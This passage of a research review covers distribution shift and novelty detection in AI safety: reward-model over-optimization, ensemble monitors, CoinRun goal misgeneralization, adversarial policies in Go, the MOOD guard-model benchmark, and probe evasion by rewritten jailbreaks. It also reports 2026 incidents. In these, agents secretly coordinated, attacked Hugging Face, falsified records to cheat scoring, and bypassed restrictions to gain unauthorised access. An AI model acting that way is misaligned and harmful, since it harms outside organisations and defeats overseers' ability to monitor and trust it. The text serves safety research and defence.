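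Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Results for single questions are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that one small proxy scored highest out of 10 was a sponge. The best of 100 was a muddled description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

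Random error in the proxy cannot explain the downturn by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score $\hat{x}$, the average gold score is

$$\hat{x} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. Because the gold score still rises, Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that length is always good, and selection will eventually reach answers that are far too long. If this explanation is right, a good novelty detector could show when to stop optimizing.

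Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimization. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make it worse. Both sizes reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, but it comes from only two model sizes. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

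Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach a given proxy score. The same KL divergence therefore reflects different amounts of optimization in the two methods, and a KL limit that is safe for one may be too loose or too strict for the other. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

Fresh data can help because it brings the selected answers into the training distribution. Suppose developers cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps and train a new proxy before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

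$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k.$$

Four rounds would therefore score about $1.4\,\beta d$ higher than a single round. Gao and colleagues expect this prediction to fail when the steps are very short, and they did not test it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to them. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but did not remove the over-optimization.

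Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much further more data lets developers optimize. In their model, each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget does not raise this limit and risks over-optimization. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Ignoring constants, doubling the achievable gain means raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

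Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992, although $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990. Growth in proportion to $M$ fitted far worse, at 0.571.

### Ensembles that penalize disagreement

Training several reward models and checking whether they disagree is one way to detect inputs that a reward model can't score reliably. This resembles ambiguity identification, with the trained models in place of the plausible rules. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

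They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies these rules to made-up scores, with a multiple of one half.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bad, overrated by four models | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
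| Bad, overrated by all five | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The mean favours the bad answer even when one model scores it correctly. The other two rules reject it in that case, but none of the three rejects it when all five models make the same mistake.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and much smaller proxies. In some runs they also mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human raters often disagree. With best-of-$n$, they tried up to 12,500 answers per prompt and found no over-optimization under either of the cautious rules, but optimizing the mean led to over-optimization when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

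Over-optimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but stopped it completely only when combined with a small KL penalty, which did not noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which did reduce performance.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reached a less favourable conclusion. Ensembles again did better than single models, and better still when their members came from separate pretraining runs instead of only separate fine-tuning runs. But the language models still exploited them, because every member made similar errors.

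These findings are compatible. Coste and colleagues measured success with one gold model, so any fault it shared with the five proxies would have gone undetected. Their result also concerns the average gold score, which rare failures might barely change. Suppose all five proxies greatly overrate one kind of bad answer that the language model writes once in a million attempts. With 12,500 attempts per prompt, that answer would appear for about 1.2% of prompts, and selection would favour it each time.

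Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement cannot reveal shared errors. Suppose judge $j$ misjudges an answer by $c + u_j$, where $c$ is the same for all judges and $u_j$ belongs to that judge alone. If these parts are independent and there are $J$ judges, the variance of the average judge's error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},$$

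while the expected disagreement, measured by the variance of the judges' scores for the same answer, is

$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The shared error $c$ is missing from the second formula. If both parts have a variance of 0.5, moving from five judges to a hundred reduces the variance of the average error only from 0.6 to 0.505, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5.

No calculation on the scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the answer were that much better and the judges were right. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as a human check or a test that runs the code, or extra assumptions about the errors.

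Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three of Coste and colleagues' rules are limits or approximations of one formula. For a positive constant $\tau$, it replaces the uncertain reward $r$ with

$$-\tau \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right].$$

A very large $\tau$ gives the mean score, a very small $\tau$ gives the lowest score, and cutting off the formula's expansion after two terms gives the variance penalty. Adding the same error to every member's score adds exactly that error to the result for any $\tau$, so making the ensemble more or less cautious cannot remove a shared error.

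Afrin and Shihab also bound how much selection can exploit the remaining errors. If the average judge's error has thin enough tails, with variance parameter $v$, the winner of $K$ candidates is overrated on average by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, apart from a constant offset for the prompt. Going from 32 candidates to 1,024 raises this bound by only about 41%. The bound also holds for searches that adapt to earlier scores, provided the errors still meet the same tail condition given everything the search has learned. An optimizer that had learned what all the judges overrate would violate this condition.

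In one test, four real judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was right for about 37% of the problems, but choosing answers by the average score of five judges found a right one for only 10%. Penalizing uncertainty gave 10.8%, which is no clear improvement. Across all the panels tested, using five judges beat using one by 2.8 percentage points. The language model solved only about 3% of problems per attempt, so these results may not apply to stronger models.

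### A coin in the wrong place

In a reward-model experiment, each episode ends when the language model finishes its answer, whereas in a video game each action affects what the agent encounters next. The best-known example of an agent going wrong in such a setting comes from CoinRun, a game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where a coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agents still avoided enemies and jumped over gaps, but they ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had apparently learned to move right rather than to get the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralization.

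*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes this kind of shift by how often the true goal and the mistaken one require different behavior. The danger is greatest when this almost never happens in training but almost always happens in use. A little variety in training can prevent the problem in CoinRun, provided the designers know which detail to vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in the level.

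*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested whether novelty detectors could prompt the agent to ask for help instead. The researchers trained one agent on the standard levels and an expert agent on levels with moved coins. They ran the standard agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins, and the expert chose the next action whenever a detector's score crossed a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds from scores on the training levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking for help.

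Five of the detectors measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action, for example by the probability of its most likely action. Two others used Deep SVDD, which learns a tight boundary around familiar examples and flags whatever falls far from the centre. One took the screen as input, and the other took the agent's internal features.

All seven detectors did better than never asking, but none clearly beat asking at random with a fixed probability at every step. This random baseline significantly outperformed the five action-based detectors and roughly matched the two that used Deep SVDD.

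The timing of the requests helps to explain this. The action-based detectors rarely reacted to a coin in the middle of the level. They mostly reacted at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed it and found nothing where the coin used to be. The researchers had moved the coin, so its new position resembles a natural shift, whereas the agent reached the bare wall through its own mistake. The detectors therefore mostly flagged novelty that the agent had caused, when it was too late to prevent the error.

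To find out how much better a detector could do, the researchers trained two help-seeking rules directly on the test levels, which would be impossible for an unforeseen change. Both rules did far better than any of the detectors. The rule that used the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The rule that used the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% of the time when it was not. It seemed to ask for help near ledges, where coins often were, rather than in response to the coins themselves.

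The researchers suggest that the agent's features do not represent the coin. The agent could ignore the coin in training without losing reward, because running right always worked. If they are correct, no detector that relies only on those features could detect that the coin had moved, however well it performs on photographs. The coin's new position would be an unknown unknown for the agent, even though the coin is visible on the screen. The evidence is indirect, since the agent might also ignore the coin if its features represented it in a form that was hard to use.

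Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports an unpublished 2026 follow-up, led by Pavel Czempin, in which the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Deep SVDD and an ensemble did not beat the simplest baseline, which decides at random at the start of each level whether to hand over control. One of the two best methods used the probability of the agent's most likely action, the same kind of confidence score as the 2017 baseline for images. The other decided at random at each step whether to ask for help.

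Asking at random at every step works like a rule based on time. If the agent asks with probability $q$ at each step, the chance that it has asked by step $t$ is

$$1 - (1-q)^t.$$

For $q = 1\%$, this is about 39% after 50 steps and 95% after 300. An agent that quickly finds the coin will usually finish alone, while one stuck at the wall will soon get help. Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall is harmless. If touching it killed the character, help would often arrive too late.

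Standard detectors had mixed results in the follow-up. Two sophisticated methods failed, but a simple standard score was among the best. There was also little room for improvement. Average returns in the published comparison range from a little over 8 to about 9.6 out of 10, so the agent already got the coin in about four out of five levels without help. Plaut suspects that detectors struggle because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those in the usual benchmarks.

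### Opponents that lead a strong player astray

An opponent's moves in a game determine much of what the other player has to respond to, even though the opponent cannot edit that player's inputs directly. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Adam Gleave and colleagues used this in two-player games between simulated robots. They froze strong agents that other researchers had trained through self-play, then trained new opponents to beat them. The new opponents needed less than 3% as much training as their victims had received.

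The new opponents won because of how the victim responded to what it observed, not because they played well. In a game where one robot has to run past another, the blocking robot collapsed into a strange pose, and the runner often fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the opponent's position from the victim, the victim did much better against this attack but worse against normal opponents.

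The victims' internal activations did look unusual. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to activations from games against normal opponents, and it assigned much lower likelihood to activations from games against the new opponents. This is encouraging for novelty detection because a monitor might be able to use the activations to notice the attack. But the researchers used the measurement only to explain the attack, not to trigger an alarm or a fallback. Training also did not penalize the new opponents for causing unusual activations, so nothing pushed them to avoid it.

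Retraining the victim against a successful opponent protected it from that opponent. The researchers then trained another, which found a different way to win.

Go provides a more demanding test because the best programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published in 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading open-source program, at settings where KataGo is superhuman. Human amateurs could beat the opponent. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a loop of stones and then surround it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed high until shortly before it lost the stones, so a drop in confidence would have come too late to be a useful warning. Strong human players could learn the strategy and use it without a computer.

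In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs: training on positions people had constructed to show the weakness, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same loop strategy. The defended programs had learned to handle the examples in their training but not the whole class of positions that caused the problem.

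### How hard each process searched, and whether it took the detector into account

The experiments differ in how strongly something selected the unfamiliar inputs, and in whether that process had any reason to avoid the detector.

| Experiment | What produced the unfamiliar inputs | Strength of the search | Did the search take the detector into account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model ensembles, best-of-$n$ | Picking the answer with the best combined score | Up to 12,500 answers per prompt | Yes, under the two cautious rules |
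| Reward-model ensembles, reinforcement learning | Training the language model on the combined score | 3,000 training steps in most runs | Yes, under the two cautious rules |
| CoinRun | Researchers moved the coin, and the agent ran past it | No search for inputs that the detectors miss | No |
| Simulated robots | An opponent trained to beat a fixed victim | Many practice games against that victim | No, the researchers examined activations afterwards |
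| Go | An opponent trained to beat KataGo | Many practice games, with access to KataGo's network | No novelty detector was in use |

Only the ensemble experiments optimized directly against a detector. Lowering the disagreement between the five reward models raised the combined score, so optimization favored answers on which they agreed. The cautious rules held up well under best-of-$n$ and less well under reinforcement learning, which can build on earlier successes instead of starting each search afresh. A more capable language model might also work out which mistakes the reward models share and deliberately write answers that trigger them. It could then find a fault that random sampling would turn up only once in many millions of answers.

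Training gave the CoinRun agent no incentive to hide its uncertainty, because asking for help did not reduce its reward and the researchers added the detectors only after training. The detectors struggled even though the agent had not learned to evade them, which makes their failure informative. Success would have been weaker evidence that detectors work on a capable agent, which might learn to appear confident if its training discouraged requests for help. Greater capability could also make detection easier, because an agent that represents its surroundings in more detail might represent the coin even when it did not need to, giving a detector a signal to use.

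The game experiments are the clearest evidence that a system can perform excellently on average and still fail in ways that an opponent can reliably cause. KataGo had become superhuman by playing against itself, so it had already trained against a strong opponent, but not one that specialised in its weaknesses. The attackers could practise against a fixed copy of the victim as often as they liked, which a real attacker might not be able to do. An operator who limits access or keeps changing the system would make such practice harder, although the Go attack also worked against some other programs without further training.

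The victim's unusual activations in the robot games remain the most promising evidence that detection can work under this kind of pressure. Carlini and Wagner's results with images suggest caution because a detector that catches nearly every attacker unaware of it can still fail against attackers who know about it. A direct test would penalize the opponent during training whenever it triggers an alarm based on the victim's activations, then measure how often the opponent still wins.

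## Language-model monitors and the record of deployed systems

Companies that deploy language models often run monitors alongside them, usually guard models, which are language models trained to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones. A guard model can fail in the same way as the tank classifier, because a new kind of misbehaviour may look nothing like the unsafe examples in its training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether novelty detectors can catch what guard models miss.

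### The MOOD benchmark

A fair test needs failures that the monitor has never seen. These are hard to find for commercial guard models, whose developers train on huge safety datasets and would add any newly published failure to the next version. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a restricted dataset of about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and about 534,000 general examples of following instructions. They left out seven kinds of failure and used them as the test in their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution):

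- jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards
- faked tool results, in which the assistant might say it has created a playlist when the software returned an error
- hidden tool use, in which the assistant secretly does something the user did not ask for, such as sending the user's data to someone else
- insecure code, which contains security flaws that the assistant does not mention
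- scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning sets out a hidden, harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection
- extreme sycophancy, in which the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully
- controlling behaviour, in which the assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful choices

A further set contains 500 harmless conversations, machine-translated into Swahili, to measure how often a monitor flags novelty that poses no danger.

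Feng and colleagues trained their monitors from base models whose training data probably already described many of these failures. They argue that this matters little because models mostly learn what counts as unsafe in later training. They also used a language model to check samples of the data for leaks. It flagged between 0.3% and 7.8% of the guard models' training conversations as matching held-out failures, but most of these were false positives.

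Feng and colleagues tried four kinds of detector:

1. An ensemble of five guard models, which uses the highest of their five scores.
2. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model trained on safe conversations predicts the text.
3. The Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal activations and those for safe training conversations.
4. A model trained to follow instructions, which rates its own certainty about whether a conversation obeys a set of written rules.

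They combined the last three with a guard model by adding the scores:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{novelty}}(x).$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce detection of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the held-out failures did not influence the setting. They then set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

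The table shows the share of each set that each of two monitors flagged. One is a guard model built on the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B. The other adds perplexity and Mahalanobis distance to the guard model. The second column classifies each set by how its cases would typically arise in use.

| Test set | Kind of shift it imitates | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Adversarial | 46.3% | 70.0% |
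| Scheming | Adversarial, by the assistant itself | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Selected, by training on users' approval | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling behaviour | Agent-caused | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Faked tool results | Selected, by training on users' approval | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | Agent-caused | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Natural, a new kind of task | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Harmless Swahili | Natural | 0.0% | 97.8% |

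The paper's main result is a rise in average recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, from 39% to about 45%. This average includes unsafe conversations of the kind used in training, where recall was already about 91%. For the seven held-out failures alone, average recall rises from 31% to 39%, a slightly larger gain, but the best monitor still misses about six in ten unfamiliar failures.

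The gain also depends on how many false alarms operators will accept. When Feng and colleagues halved the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, the two detectors together raised the paper's average by less than two percentage points. A service with millions of conversations a day might need an even lower rate.

The guard ensemble scored 37.1% on the paper's average, slightly worse than a single guard model. Its five members gave highly correlated scores, a problem that also limited the ensembles of reward models.

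Adding novelty detectors sometimes helped as much as using a far larger guard model. In the Qwen2.5 family of models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors averaged 36.7%, and one about 20 times larger averaged 36.0% without them. In the Gemma family, however, the smallest guard model reached 34.8% with both detectors, while one about 13 times larger reached 40.4% alone. Feng and colleagues suspect that poor training settings held back the larger Gemma model, so the gap might otherwise have been wider. Novelty detection therefore looks like an efficient addition to a guard model, but it may make up for a 20-fold difference in size only in the Qwen2.5 family.

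The combined monitor flagged nearly all of the harmless Swahili conversations but less than 1% of the insecure code, a rate no better than random flagging. Swahili is very unusual relative to the training data, but a conversation's language has no bearing on whether it is safe. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data cut its false alarms on this set from 98.4% to 7.6% without reducing its average recall. Once developers know about a harmless kind of novelty, they can therefore prevent most of the false alarms it causes with little extra data.

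Feng and colleagues also examined why the detectors miss so many failures. Perplexity is averaged over a whole conversation, so a single false statement about a tool has little effect on it, whereas sycophantic replies raise it because they contain many unusual words. The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard model's activations, which varied mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. It helped most with failures whose activations lay far from that line. Training may not lead a guard model to represent other differences, just as it may not have led the CoinRun agent to represent the coin.

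Training on more varied data is a possible alternative to novelty detection. The researchers tested this by training guard models on six of the seven held-out failures and testing them on the remaining one. To isolate the effect of variety, they compared each result with the share of cases caught by at least one of six guard models, each trained on only one of those six failures. For the 9-billion-parameter model, training on all six together raised recall on scheming from 58% to 82% but lowered it on jailbreaks from 69% to 61%. Most of the other differences were small.

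### Test cases that do not respond to the monitor

Several MOOD sets imitate adversarial or selected shift, but Feng and colleagues collected or generated all of them in advance. As under natural shift, the cases therefore come from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the monitor.

In one example from the scheming set, the assistant writes in a visible scratchpad that it intends to harm the user and should avoid making this obvious, then gives dangerous advice in a friendly tone. The monitor also reads the scratchpad, so an assistant trying to evade it would have good reason not to write its plan there.

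The jailbreaks were real attacks, but they targeted other models' safeguards. The rise in recall from 46% to 70% is good evidence that a monitor can flag attacks designed to get past a different system as unusual. It is weaker evidence that the monitor would stop an attacker who can try again. If each jailbreak has an independent 30% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance that at least one of five does is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%, and an attacker who learned from the failures could do better.

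### Natural shift and attacks on a production monitor

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tests the same monitors under natural shift and under attack. The monitors are probes trained to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the activations of the language model it monitors. The model computes these activations anyway, so running a probe takes far less compute than running a second language model.

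The researchers trained most of their probes only on fairly short inputs, then tested them on very long requests that included entire codebases. Inputs also grow longer naturally when people paste in long documents. An existing kind of probe missed nearly 90% of harmful requests of this length, while the researchers' redesigned probe missed about 3%. The new probe scores short stretches of text and uses the highest score, so harmless text around a harmful passage does not lower the result.

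The redesign greatly improved performance under one natural shift but made almost no difference against attacks in which another language model had rewritten a harmful request to disguise it. Both probes missed a little over four in ten of these attacks.

The results for all 16 classifiers in the study are less stark, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 between miss rates on long requests and miss rates on rewritten attacks. Classifiers that miss fewer of one tend to miss fewer of the other. This may partly reflect how readily each classifier flags requests in general. The probe that missed the fewest rewritten attacks also flagged more than 40% of harmless long requests.

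An overall score can hide these differences. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because nearly all real requests are harmless. The classifier with the best overall score was a general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt. Its weighted error was about 2%, but it missed about one in five rewritten attacks.

The researchers also passed the probe's uncertain cases to a larger language model, a form of abstention. Passing on about 8% of cases gave a lower error than either system alone, though with wide error bars. This helps with cases the probe scores with low confidence, but an adaptive attacker would look for harmful requests that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because those never reach the larger model.

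The attacks in the set the researchers call "adaptive red teaming" were not fully adaptive, because each request was rewritten only once. The researchers first tried revising each attack after feedback on whether it had worked, but this was not significantly better than a single rewrite. They do not claim to have solved adaptive attacks, and their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of such attacks. Their work has informed the probes that now monitor user-facing Gemini, but the published miss rates were measured on prepared test sets, not on attacks against the deployed probes.

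In one attempt to automate the search for attacks, the program sometimes selected prompts that crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing reply as a success. This was a small example of selected shift. The researchers had to change the scoring to direct the search towards the attacks they wanted.

### How people evade image filters

Filters for spam and explicit images have faced real opponents for much longer than language-model monitors have. In 2019, Yuan and colleagues studied explicit images that spammers had altered to get past filters, for purposes such as advertising and phishing. Goldwasser and colleagues report that the spammers used obvious distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle over part of the picture. Yuan and colleagues sorted the distortions into seven main types and thought the spammers probably relied on a fixed set of tricks rather than the optimization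 that researchers use to find tiny pixel changes.

This fits Gilmer and colleagues' argument that real attackers need not keep their changes tiny, so a realistic test of an image filter should include large, visible changes.

The finding also gives some support for using tests collected in advance. If spammers keep reusing the same seven kinds of distortion, past evasions are a reasonable guide to future ones, and developers can train on them. A detector that catches such evasions is useful even if it would fail against an expert with unlimited attempts.

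But the spammers' methods were probably a response to the filters of the time. Someone who can get an image through with a coloured rectangle has no reason to use anything more sophisticated. If a new filter stops all seven distortions, spammers may look for an eighth, or start using the optimization methods they had ignored. Kramár and colleagues found that a language model could disguise many requests in a single attempt, which suggests that some of this work now takes little effort. The sample may also be incomplete, because researchers can study only the evasions that someone notices.

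A good test could begin with recent evasions from the deployed service. Testers with a realistic budget would then see which attempts the filter blocks and adapt their methods. Reporting the miss rate after one, ten and a thousand attempts would show how quickly the protection weakens.

### Two incidents in 2026

Recent incidents offer some evidence about agent-caused shift outside controlled experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents, usually ones whose tasks were accidentally impossible, found a way to communicate. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging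 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them so that they could cheat.

The designers had not planned for agents that could talk to each other. Once the board existed, each agent that found it encountered shared plans, assigned tasks and pressure to help, all created by earlier agents. The distribution shift therefore grew as more agents joined. A detector that judged each agent separately, against records of agents working alone, might have flagged the first messages as novel, but it would have had no examples of what hundreds of cooperating agents might do next.

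Recognising an unusual situation did not make the agents stop. Many expressed excitement in their reasoning when they found the board, and agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the board took part. Plaut's proposal therefore depends on agents asking for help as well as detecting unfamiliar situations, and these agents did not ask for help.

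The agents also developed ways to falsify the records of their actions, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check those records for cheating. Wijk and colleagues found falsified outputs in about 7% of the records they examined. All the cases they saw were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out others that were harder to spot. Their automated search missed several cases that they found by other means.

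The agents did little to disguise their written reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. They had no reason to manipulate this signal, and it was useful after the event. The same was true of the unusual activations in the robot games.

The board began on 8 July and the attack peaked on 11 July. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using similar unsanctioned boards in training since May. Most of the details come from messages and about 1,300 records that the investigators searched afterwards, often with the help of unreliable AI agents.

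The second case is a set of smaller incidents reported in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than earlier incidents. But these actions gave Claude access to systems and data that the restrictions were meant to block, so its own choices created the unfamiliar situations.

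Anthropic says these are the cases it has identified so far. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes more fully how the company found four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A search of about 141,000 records found three of the cases. The fourth happened in January, but the search missed the group of records that contained it, and Anthropic discovered the case only after finding those records in August.

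The company then scanned about 481 million records. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging evidence that it can find similar incidents, but weaker evidence that it can find harmful actions that leave no obvious trace of internet access or that Claude would not recognise as a problem.

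### How often detection worked

Incidents show that a kind of failure is possible, but they do not reveal how often a detector prevents it. Suppose agents get into dangerous, unforeseen situations $N$ times. A detector stops a share $c$ of these, and people later discover a share $r$ of the rest. The number of known incidents is then about

$$N(1-c)\,r.$$

The number of known incidents alone is not enough to tell an excellent detector from a useless one. There would be four known incidents if a detector stopped 996 of 1,000 dangerous situations and people discovered all the others, but also if it stopped none of 40 and people discovered only a tenth of them.

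Knowing the number of trials is not enough to calculate a detector's miss rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 test runs (about 21%) by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access in this unusual test, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were switched off, so the 21% measures only how often the model took such actions under those conditions. The safeguards were also off in the four cases found by searching records. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation.

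The response to an incident can also make later evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier for detecting attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. If fewer incidents follow, the classifier may be working, or the agents may have fewer chances to cause harm.

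Developers could estimate $c$ more directly by planting known dangerous cases among ordinary ones and counting how many the detector stops. They would also need to keep records of the real cases it stopped and have people check a random sample of those it let through. Planted cases written in advance would have the same limitation as MOOD's, so some would have to come from testers or agents that can respond to the detector.
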